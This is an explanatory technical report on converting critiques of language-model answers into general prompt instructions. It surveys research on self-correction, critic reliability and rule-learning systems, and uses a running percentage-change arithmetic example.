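# Turning Language Model Critiques into Reusable Prompt Instructions

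## From a comment on one answer to an instruction for all of them

Turning critiques into prompt instructions is a way to improve a system built on large language models without retraining the models. A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it, such as the answer to a question. A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with one answer and, often, how to fix it. An instruction is a general sentence in the prompt, meant for future questions. Researchers also call such sentences rules, lessons, principles, insights, or experiences, and they call the stored set a playbook, cheatsheet, memory, or experience library. This report uses "instruction" and "instruction list" for all of these.

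### Generator, critic and reviser

Critiques usually arise in a loop where a generator writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a reviser uses the comment to rewrite the answer. Three different models can fill these roles, or one model can fill all three with a separate role prompt for each. A role prompt is a fixed instruction that tells the model which job it has.

In a school arithmetic problem, a shop cuts a 50-dollar price by 20% and then raises it by 20%, and the generator has to find the final price. The generator answers 50 dollars, as if the two changes cancelled out. The critic writes that the second 20% applies to 40 dollars, not to 50, so the rise is 8 dollars and the answer is 48. The reviser correctly changes the answer to 48 dollars.

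Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-REFINE*, wrote this loop down for a single model $M$:

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

Here $x$ is the question, each $p$ is a role prompt, the bars join texts end to end, $y_t$ is the answer after $t$ revisions and $f_t$ is the critique of that answer. The reviser gets every earlier answer and critique, which helps it avoid repeating a mistake within the loop. The loop ran for at most four rounds, and no weights changed. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, which ranged from writing dialogue to speeding up code. On maths problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because the critic could not reliably detect errors.

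The researchers prompted the critic for feedback that was actionable, meaning that it named a change to make, and specific, meaning that it pointed to the phrase that needed changing. When they substituted generic feedback, the score for reversing the sentiment of a text fell from 43.2 to 31.2, while the score for speeding up code fell only slightly, from 27.5 to 26.0. So detail makes a critique more useful to the reviser, sometimes much more, but it also ties the critique to one answer. For example, the reviser of the price question needs to know that the second 20% applies to 40 dollars, but that comment wouldn't help with a question about salaries.

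### The critique disappears

Suppose the next question is about a monthly salary of 2,000 dollars that rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, which leaves 1,980 dollars. The generator has the same prompt and weights as before, and its context (the text available to it) doesn't include the critique of the price question. If it answers 2,000, the critic has to find the same error again and the reviser has to fix it again. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, describes this as a lost learning signal, since the critique's content is gone once the context resets.

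Gallego also estimates that self-correction typically doubles or triples the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) used for each question. More recent descriptions of the loop have the same structure. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the generator-critic pattern is a short chain that improves a draft before delivery and then stops.

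*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same year as Self-Refine, was an early attempt to keep critiques for longer. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a further model call writes a reflection on what went wrong. The actor then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The score may be just a pass or fail, and the reflection adds the diagnosis, for instance that one early action caused the wrong actions that followed. The agent usually kept one to three reflections in memory, because the models of the time accepted only short prompts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials.

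That is a strong result for repeatable tasks. But the reflections apply only to the task that produced them, so the agent starts over with each new task. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) object in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* that the agent must then relearn lessons that would have carried over, such as not walking the same path twice in a maze. Many real tasks also can't be retried. A chess opponent will not replay the same moves, and a failed recipe may have used up the ingredients.

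### An instruction that helps on different questions

The further step is to write down something that improves answers to questions other than the one that prompted it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) took this step in *ExpeL*, soon after Reflexion. Their agent uses Reflexion to retry each training task several times, and stores its successes and failures. A model then compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for common patterns in successes from different tasks, and writes "insights". It is instructed to write generally applicable rules and not to mention the attempts themselves. At test time the agent gets one try at each unseen task, with the full list of insights in its prompt. The prompt also includes the agent's own past successes on the most similar training tasks as worked examples, so the agent's overall performance doesn't by itself show how much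 the insights contribute.

Gallego gives an example of this change in wording. The raw feedback on one text was "You failed to use synesthetic language in paragraph 2." The stored version dropped the paragraph number and became a general principle: prefer images that blend the senses, such as colours that sound. In a run of 12 writing tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with a memory of such principles and 0.52 without feedback or memory. This is encouraging, but all tasks of one type shared a hidden marking scheme, so a lesson from one text was almost bound to apply to the next of its type. Two reasoning questions, by contrast, may have no errors in common.

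For the price question, a candidate instruction might be "Apply each percentage change to the amount that the previous change left." It doesn't mention the shop or the numbers 50 and 40, and it also gives the right method for the salary question. Only testing can show whether adding it to a generator's prompt leads to more correct answers, since some plausible-sounding instructions will have no effect or do harm.

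### Prompts and weights

A system can store what it has learned in two places, an instruction or the weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training sets. Tao, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* that a model can update "in-weight or in-context". A frozen model keeps its weights while its prompts change. A weight update is any training step that changes the weights, whether the model imitates good answers or receives rewards for its own.

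Both routes have the same goal, and Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on automatic prompt improvement, state it in one formula:

$$(\Pi^*, \Theta^*) = \arg\max_{\Pi,\,\Theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu\big(\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\big]$$

$\Phi$ is the whole system, with its generator, critic and reviser. $\Pi$ contains their prompts and $\Theta$ contains their weights. A task consists of an input $x$ and the information $m$ needed to score the output, such as a known correct answer or a set of unit tests. The metric $\mu$ gives the output a score between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the range of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. In the running example, $x$ is the price question, $m$ is 48, and $\mu$ is 1 for an answer of 48 and 0 for anything else. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the search to a budget of $B$ rollouts, where a rollout is one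 complete attempt by the system at one task, with its score.

The average matters because an instruction can fix the answer to the price question but spoil the answers to two others of equal weight, which lowers the average. Developers can't compute this average exactly because it includes questions that have not arrived yet, so they estimate it on a held-out set of questions that they don't use to write the instructions. Prompt methods hold the weights $\Theta$ fixed and search over the prompts $\Pi$. Ordinary training changes $\Theta$ with $\Pi$ fixed, and some recent systems change both.

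Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, note that text in the context can be used on the next task without any training. But the context window is limited, and the model must process its contents on every call. Weights take up no context, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps on one task can hurt on others. People can also read and delete an instruction. Instructions work even with models whose owners keep the weights private, which was one reason Zhao and colleagues gave for working with prompts.

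In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compare revising a prompt to training a model's weights. The written diagnosis of a failure acts as the gradient, the signal that determines which way ordinary training moves the weights, and the edit to the instruction list acts as the training step. They call the match functional, not formal, because a diagnosis can be wrong, vague or self-contradictory in ways that a real gradient cannot. Revising prompts also brings the usual difficulties of machine learning. Rewriting the list after one odd failure makes it swing back and forth instead of settling, and a fix for a rare case can overwrite advice that worked.

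### GRPO and LoRA

The weight-update method that researchers most often set against written instructions is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is a form of reinforcement learning: the model tries, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce what earned a high one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

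$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the generator answers the price question four times and gets 48, 50, 50 and 50. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less so, with a cap on how much one update rewards such a shift and a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. With right-or-wrong rewards the advantage depends only on the share $q$ of right answers, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets out: it is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ for a wrong one. A rare success therefore counts for a lot. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, in which a single right answer would have an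 advantage of about 7.9. (Not everyone keeps the division; Mirtaheri and colleagues only subtract the mean.)

In basic GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If an answer correctly works out the 40 dollars and then goes wrong, training makes the correct step less likely along with the mistake. A critique can separate the two. If all four answers are 50, every reward equals the mean and the advantage is zero, so the question contributes no reward signal, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. A critic with access to the correct answer could still explain the error. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps GRPO's comparison within a group but replaces the number $A_i$ with a lesson in words, which goes into the prompt of a frozen model.

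*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. $BA$ can be folded into $W_0$ after training, so the finished model runs no slower.

### From critique to instruction in five steps

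It takes five steps to turn the critic's remark about 40 dollars into an instruction worth including in a prompt. In the second step, a model call known as the reflector reads answers and feedback and proposes instructions.

| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Questions, the generator's answers and, where they exist, known correct answers or other reliable checks | Critiques, each with its question, answer and score |
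| Generalise | Critiques | Candidate instructions free of the details of any one question |
| Merge | Candidate instructions and the current instruction list | An updated list without duplicates or contradictions |
| Place | The updated list and the role prompts | New prompts for generator, critic and reviser |
| Test | Old prompts, new prompts and a held-out set | A decision to keep or drop the change, with counts of answers it repaired and answers it broke |

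In the running example, collecting yields the comment that the answer is 48, and generalising turns it into the sentence about applying each change to the amount left by the previous one. The salary question may then yield a second candidate, that equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. The merging step determines whether this adds anything. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), for instance, uses a merging prompt that requests only insights missing from the current list. The wording then depends on where the sentence is placed, because a generator needs instructions for calculating and a critic needs instructions for checking. The test compares the old and new prompts on percentage questions not used in the earlier steps, and on other kinds of questions, where the new sentence might make the answers worse.

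Mistakes do more harm further down this table. A wrong critique can spoil one answer. But if the critic had approved the 50 dollars on the grounds that equal percentages cancel, and the reflector had turned that reasoning into a rule, the error would have gone into the prompt for every later question, including the ones the generator used to get right.

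## Collecting critiques that are correct and informative

A critique has to be correct and explain the error, because a reflector can't reliably identify what went wrong from "the answer is wrong" alone. Developers can check both requirements later if they store enough information with each critique.

### What to record

For the price question, a full record looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
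| Question | A shop cuts a 50-dollar price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. What is the final price? |
| Answer | 50 dollars |
| Reasoning | The price falls by 20% and rises by 20%, so the changes cancel. |
| Score | 0 |
| Source of the verdict | Known answer (48) |
| First wrong step | "The changes cancel" |
| Critique | The second 20% applies to 40 dollars, so the rise is 8 dollars, not 10. |

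The record should include the generator's reasoning because one wrong answer can have several causes, each needing a different instruction. For example, the generator may have treated equal percentages as canceling out, or it may have misread the question as asking for the original price.

A right answer can come from faulty reasoning too, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that the reasoning is worth copying. If the shop had cut the price by 20% and then raised it by 25%, the price would have returned to 50 dollars, and a generator that wrongly assumes rises and falls always cancel would have scored 1. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a critic compared the reasoning behind pairs of candidate answers and almost all of it was invalid on both sides.

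The reflector can use the first wrong step to decide which part of the reasoning to write about, but identifying that step is the hardest part of a critique for models. *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023) traced poor self-correction to models' inability to find logical mistakes, and found that models could often fix a mistake when given its location.

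Giving a model the wrong location for an error may be worse than giving it no location. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 school maths problems and asked each to locate the first error in its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its wrong answers without a location and 15.5% with the location it had picked. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The abstract reports that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, a sample too small to be conclusive. It seems safer to take the first wrong step from a worked solution or a calculation, and to leave the location field empty when neither exists.

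### How far to trust each source of a verdict

A known answer is the best source of correct critiques, but it can still mislead because a person or program has to decide whether two differently written answers are equal. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, had three models mark the same answers to olympiad problems, and each pair of models disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of them. A known answer also shows only whether a response is right, so a model still has to explain why. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a critic the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution, but some of its critiques were still incorrect or ambiguous, or missed the step that mattered.

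An executed test comes next. For code, this usually means running the program on unit tests, which can miss errors on inputs they don't cover. For maths, a model can write a short program that recomputes the answer, but it may misread the question just as the generator did. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) describes a checker that first looks for gaps in the reasoning and then chooses between a Python interpreter, a logic solver and a search engine. With GPT-4o, its verdicts on competition maths were right 85% of the time with these tools and 75% without them. The tools raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on general-knowledge questions and 3 on logic puzzles.

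A separate critic without tools ranks third. In the geometry work, GPT-5.4 received a problem and a proposed answer without the reasoning, so it effectively had to solve the problem again. Of the answers it rejected with high confidence, 78.4% were wrong and the rest were correct.

The model that wrote the answer is the weakest source of critiques, although it is always available. It may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, and it may reject a correct answer.

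### A worked count of false critiques

Suppose the generator answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. The critic catches 80% of the errors and falsely faults 10% of the correct answers:

$$0.8 \times 30 = 24 \text{ true critiques} \qquad 0.1 \times 70 = 7 \text{ false critiques}$$

That makes 31 critiques, of which 7, or about 23%, are wrong before the reflector has generalised anything. More generally, if $w$ is the share of wrong answers, $c$ the share of errors that the critic catches and $f$ the share of correct answers that it faults, the false share of the critiques is

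$$\frac{f(1-w)}{cw + f(1-w)}$$

The share of false critiques grows as the generator improves. If only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, the same critic produces 8 true critiques and 9 false ones. A team with a strong generator therefore needs a much more careful critic or known correct answers.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. With 30 wrong answers, if a critic caught every error, 19% of its critiques would still be false, while halving the false alarms instead would lower that share to 13%. The two goals can also conflict. In *MMPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice flawed inputs, models that caught more flaws could also raise more false alarms on valid inputs, and cautious models were right more often when they objected. A cautious critic is usually the better choice for collecting instructions, because a missed error loses only one example, while a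 false critique can become a rule.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its simplified mathematical model, critiques in the prompt function as labels do in ordinary training, so inaccurate critiques do the same damage as wrong labels.

A developer who knew the correct answers could delete the 7 false critiques and find the 6 errors that the critic missed. They would still need to check the 24 true critiques, because a critic can correctly reject an answer but give the wrong reason.

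### Why self-criticism is a weak source for reasoning

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers to the maths problems, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than corrected a mistake.

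Huang and colleagues showed where some of the gains reported in earlier papers came from. Some came from using the known answer to stop the loop as soon as the model was right, so that revision could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% under that rule. Another gain came from a weak first prompt. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task of writing text that includes a set of given concepts, but its critique prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. With a fuller first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. This result supports turning critiques into instructions, at least for this task, because the same information helped more before the answer than after it.

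*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no fair demonstration that prompted self-criticism works on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as combining four given numbers to make 24. The survey also found wide agreement that models can improve an answer when the feedback is reliable, so the main difficulty was producing reliable feedback.

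Newer models are better at correcting themselves, but it still matters how easy an answer is to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction in five models without outside feedback. The models' combined scores rose on every benchmark. The largest gains came on a logic task that requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Mistral Large rose there from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

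On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, which was more than a quarter of those it had originally got right. Nearly half of the changes that affected correctness were therefore harmful, so the critiques behind them would be a poor source of prompt instructions, even if a developer who cares only about the final score could accept the small gain.

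Part of the weakness depends on whose answer the model thinks it is reading. For *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply. The "blind spot" compares how often the model still reached the correct answer in the two cases:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

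A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and from 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in long reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Reasoning models, whose training contains many examples of a model catching its own mistakes, had little or no blind spot.

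This suggests the easy precaution of starting a new conversation with the critic and presenting the answer as someone else's. But the 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted. When models were shown their own real errors as another person's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the ones they had previously let stand. Starting a new conversation is still worthwhile, but it can't replace an outside check.

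### A correct critique may change nothing

Whether a critique leads the reviser to a new answer is not a reliable test for keeping it, because revisers also act on false critiques. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that chemistry models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones when they were told that their answer was wrong, whether or not it was.

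In a multi-agent maths study, Yang and colleagues examined the opposite failure, in which a reviser ignores a correct critique. They gave 4,181 competition problems to four systems that all used gpt-oss-120b in every role. One system answered once, and another worked alone but could retry after a failed submission. A third was a pipeline in which a planner broke down the problem, an executor wrote the answer and a reviewer criticised it. In the fourth, three equal agents discussed a shared draft and had to approve it unanimously.

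| | Pipeline with reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate under the reviewer's guidance | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more accurate reviewer but solved fewer problems because its executor usually kept its old answer. Both systems beat the lone model with retries, which solved 78.8%, but they used about 8 and 13 times as many tokens per problem. Ignoring the reviewer helped when the reviewer wrongly faulted a correct answer. The pipeline kept the correct answer in 92% of these cases, and the group in only 71%.

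The two systems differ in more than how they handle critiques, so the comparison doesn't prove that ignored critiques caused the gap. Yang and colleagues therefore also changed the pipeline itself. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique backfired. It changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful critiques, and the pipeline solved 82.5% of the problems. Apparently the executor could acknowledge a critique without acting on it. When they instead put the critique directly into the text the executor worked from, the pipeline solved 86.3%, although the executor acted on useful critiques less often than in the original version (22.7%). In a smaller run with Google's Gemma 3, the reviews were again accurate but often not acted on.

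Someone collecting critiques should therefore judge them against the known answer or the test, regardless of what the reviser did next, because a correct critique can be a good source for an instruction even if the reviser ignored it. Keeping only critiques that were followed by a changed answer would have discarded two thirds of the pipeline's useful ones.

### Detail, and when the model reads it

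More informative critiques help on average. Jiang and colleagues let models retry a question up to ten times with one of three kinds of feedback. In the simplest, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In the second, the model saw the correct answer and wrote its own explanation of the error. In the third, a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback so the model couldn't copy it.

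On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only whether its answer was correct. Every model still scored below what it could have reached by using all the feedback, and the best ones fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model did not incorporate a clear and accurate critique.

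The same masking is useful when collecting critiques for a reflector, since a critique that can't name the answer has to describe the method.

The benefit of detail also depends on whether the model writes a new solution or edits the old one. Han and colleagues tried both with GPT-4o on answers that VerifiAgent had rejected. Each table cell gives the overall accuracy with a new solution, then with an edited one.

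| Feedback | Competition maths | Logic (ProverQA) | General knowledge (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| "Incorrect" only | 69.7 / 71.7 | 76.0 / 77.3 | 84.3 / 84.7 |
| With the reason for the error | 74.9 / 72.3 | 77.0 / 74.7 | 85.6 / 84.3 |
| With the reason and a suggested fix | 73.4 / 72.6 | 77.6 / 74.3 | 86.0 / 83.8 |

The paper describes fresh solutions as consistently better, but its figures support this only when the feedback explains the error. When the feedback gave only a verdict, editing did slightly better on all three sets. An explanation made edited answers worse on the logic and general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the model stayed too close to its faulty solution. Many of these differences are only a point or two, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single difference.

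Writing a fresh solution is also closer to following an instruction, because the model reads the advice before it starts. The result is therefore mildly encouraging for written instructions, but it isn't direct evidence for them, because the explanation was about the same question the model was answering.

### Which records the reflector should read

A developer must choose which of the collected records to show the reflector. Failures contain the errors, but a reflector shown only failures might rewrite something that was working. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine strategies for choosing records on five sets of questions, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both generator and reflector.

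In each of 20 rounds, the model answered 20 training questions using the current prompt. The reflector then wrote five new versions of the prompt, each after reading three of the results. In most strategies, a new version had to beat the old one on its three questions before it went on to a larger calibration set, which determined the final choice. The search did not use the test questions. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the strategies.

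| What the reflector read | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench (maths) | GPQA (science) | HotpotQA (facts from several texts) | IFBench (following instructions) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +33.7 | +7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +8.0 |
| Failures and successes, balanced | +28.2 | +6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | +6.2 | +7.5 |
| Random mix of results | +13.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
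| No examples and a random mix, in alternating calls to the reflector | +12.6 | +3.6 | −2.7 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +5.2 |
| No examples | +6.8 | +5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| No examples, but a test on three questions | +12.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +4.5 |

Failures alone gave the largest average gain, but most of it came from one set, LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Without that set, the average gain from failures alone was about 1.5 points, slightly less than the balanced mix's gain of just over 2. Failures look like the best starting point for mathematics, but there is no clear winner in the table for other subjects.

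Learning from failures alone risks spoiling answers that were already right, but this was a problem on only some tasks. On LiveBench-Math, the prompt written from failures repaired 63.8% of the wrong answers in the first test run and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. The prompt written from the balanced mix spoiled 25.0%, even though its reflector had also seen successes. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the failures-only prompt spoiled 19 right answers and repaired 14 wrong ones. All eight strategies that changed the GPQA prompt lowered the average score. Better evidence may not help much when the generator lacks the knowledge to answer, although the study didn't test this explanation.

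A reflector that saw no examples, only the task description and the current prompt, gained 4.5 points on average when followed by a quick test of its suggestions, compared with 3.6 for a reflector that read a random mix of real results. Some of the benefit that people credit to critiques may therefore come from trying several prompts and keeping the best.

Using a model to judge the new prompts gained 2.2 points, less than the 3.6 points gained by scoring all of them on their three questions. The differences between strategies are uncertain because Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per set of questions, and an unchanged prompt's score could change by about a point when they retested it. They used the same small model throughout, with its extended reasoning turned off.

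The last two strategies differed in what the reflector could write. In one, it was told to include facts and formulas from the examples, and in the other, it could write only general procedures and answer formats. Including facts raised scores by 4.6 points on average and leaving them out raised scores by 3.7, but the better choice depended on the task. Including facts raised scores by 6.2 points on HotpotQA but lowered them by 2.2 on OlympiadBench, where each new problem may need different facts.

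## Rewriting a critique as an instruction that transfers

An instruction transfers if it improves answers to questions the reflector has not seen. The critique of the price question is that the second 20% applies to 40 dollars. The reflector can turn this critique into an instruction that transfers in five steps.

### The conversion

1. Remove the details of the question. Without the shop and the dollar amounts, the critique becomes "A later percentage change applies to the changed amount, not to the original one."
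2. Name the condition under which the instruction applies, here "when percentages are applied one after another". The generator has to recognise the condition from the question alone. "When you have used the wrong starting amount" is useless, since a generator that knew this would not need the instruction.
3. State the action: "compute each on the latest amount". It should be something the generator can do, not a quality such as care.
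4. Give the reason if it helps. A reason ("because each change alters the amount that the next one applies to") makes doubtful cases easier to judge, but it takes up context on every call. An instruction this plain can do without one.
5. Check that the instruction fixes the error it came from. Put it in the prompt, ask the price question again, several times if the answers vary, and look for 48.

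The resulting instruction is "When percentages are applied one after another, compute each on the latest amount." The table compares it with three weaker candidates. The café question looks similar, but its percentages are not applied one after another. In it, 20% of a café's 50 customers order tea and 30% order coffee. Both percentages refer to all 50 customers, so 15 order coffee.

| Candidate instruction | Price question (48) | Salary question (1,980) | Café question (15) |
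|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer $48" | Gives 48 | No use | No use |
| "Check your arithmetic" | Little use, because the method is wrong and not the sums | Little use | No use |
| "When a question has two percentages, take the second from what the first leaves" | Gives 48 | Gives 1,980 | Gives 12, which is wrong |
| "When percentages are applied one after another, compute each on the latest amount" | Gives 48 | Gives 1,980 | Does not apply |

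"Answer $48" passes the check in step 5 perfectly. That check removes instructions that do nothing, but it can't detect one that is too narrow or too wide. A second question of the same kind catches the first fault and a lookalike such as the café question catches the second, so it is worth asking the reflector for both. A prompt for the conversion could read:

```
You will see a question, a wrong answer with its reasoning,
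the correct answer, and a critique.

1. Name the mistake in the method in one sentence.
2. Write one instruction for future questions in this form:
   "When [something visible in the question], [what to do]."
   Add "because [reason]" only if the action is unclear without it.
3. Leave out all names, numbers and answers from this question.
4. Write one new question where the instruction applies and one
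   similar-looking question where it does not. Solve both.
5. If no general instruction would have prevented the mistake,
   write NONE.
```

Someone should check the solutions from line 4, since a reflector that calculates percentages incorrectly will also get its own test questions wrong. Line 5 is included because a model required to write a rule will write one even when the error was only a copying slip.

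### Retesting a rule on its own mistake

*Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) describes TRAN (Tuning-free Rule Accumulation), an early system for turning a model's mistakes into reusable rules. Questions arrive one at a time, and the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. When the model is wrong, TRAN gives it the correct answer and prompts it to explain the reasons behind that answer, shorten the explanation, and then write separate rules in the form "if..., then...".

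The model then answers the same question again with each new rule in its prompt. If $f$ is the model, $x$ the question and $y$ the correct answer, a rule $r$ survives only if

$$f(x, r) = y$$

When no rule passes the test, TRAN stores the question with other unsolved mistakes, retrieves similar ones, and prompts the model for a rule that covers several of them. These rules must pass the same test. For each later question, a word-matching search picks three rules from a collection of at most 100.

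The retest matters because a model can turn its mistake into a rule even after it is given the correct answer, as a dialogue in the paper's appendix shows. The model had to say who was not resistant to change in a family that had moved to a new city, where the child enjoyed exploring and the grandfather stayed at home feeling sad. It answered that there was not enough information. TRAN then gave it the correct answer, the child. The model listed some sensible reasons for that answer but again concluded that there was not enough information. Its first rule was that nobody can judge a person's resistance to change without explicit information, which would lead to the same mistake.

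Yang and colleagues mainly tested TRAN on BBQ-Lite, seven sets of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, using the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. TRAN's rules raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 91.6%, while asking the model to think step by step without rules gave 85.3%. When the prompt also contained four similar past questions and their answers, the rules helped less, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 92.3%. Gains were smaller on other tasks, with accuracy rising by 2 points in sorting news by topic and 0.4 points in spotting offensive tweets.

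The rules carried over to new questions. With 200 training questions and 50 unseen test questions for each set, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 85.1%. These numbers are mostly of historical interest now, and the stereotype questions suited the method unusually well. For example, one rule warned against assuming that someone is rich or poor when the text gives no information about money. Such a rule applies to many questions that offer "not enough information" as an option, and few reasoning errors recur as often as this one.

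Writing rules from several mistakes at once also helped. When Yang and colleagues removed that step, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.3 points on the three sets they checked. This makes sense because a reflector given both the price and salary mistakes can identify the shop as irrelevant.

The evidence for transfer between topics is weaker. Rules from questions about physical appearance improved answers about social class by 10 points, although rules from the social-class questions themselves had no effect. But with 50 questions, 10 points is five answers, and the rule the system retrieved most often was about the corporal punishment of children.

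### How general the wording should be

A reflector can write one lesson for each mistake or condense all the lessons into a few broad ones. Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) tried both in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*. Their method, LEAP, starts from a few worked examples, usually three. The model answers each example question 15 times without seeing the solution, with enough randomness that some answers are wrong. For each wrong answer, it compares its reasoning with the correct reasoning, explains the error and writes a lesson about what to watch for in future. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to look for the general principle and not to focus on the one example.

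The resulting sentences are the "low-level" principles. One more call condenses them into about five "high-level" principles that should not depend on any example. At test time, the prompt contains the worked examples plus one of the two lists. Preparation takes about 34 model calls, and the same model does every step.

The table gives accuracy in percent for selected results, including several failures. DROP questions require calculations based on a passage of text, and MATH contains competition problems.

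| Model and task | Worked examples only | With low-level principles | With high-level principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DROP | 72.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4, MATH | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo, DROP | 83.4 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude-2, GSM8K | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 28.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2-70B with GPT-4's principles, GSM8K | 52.5 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

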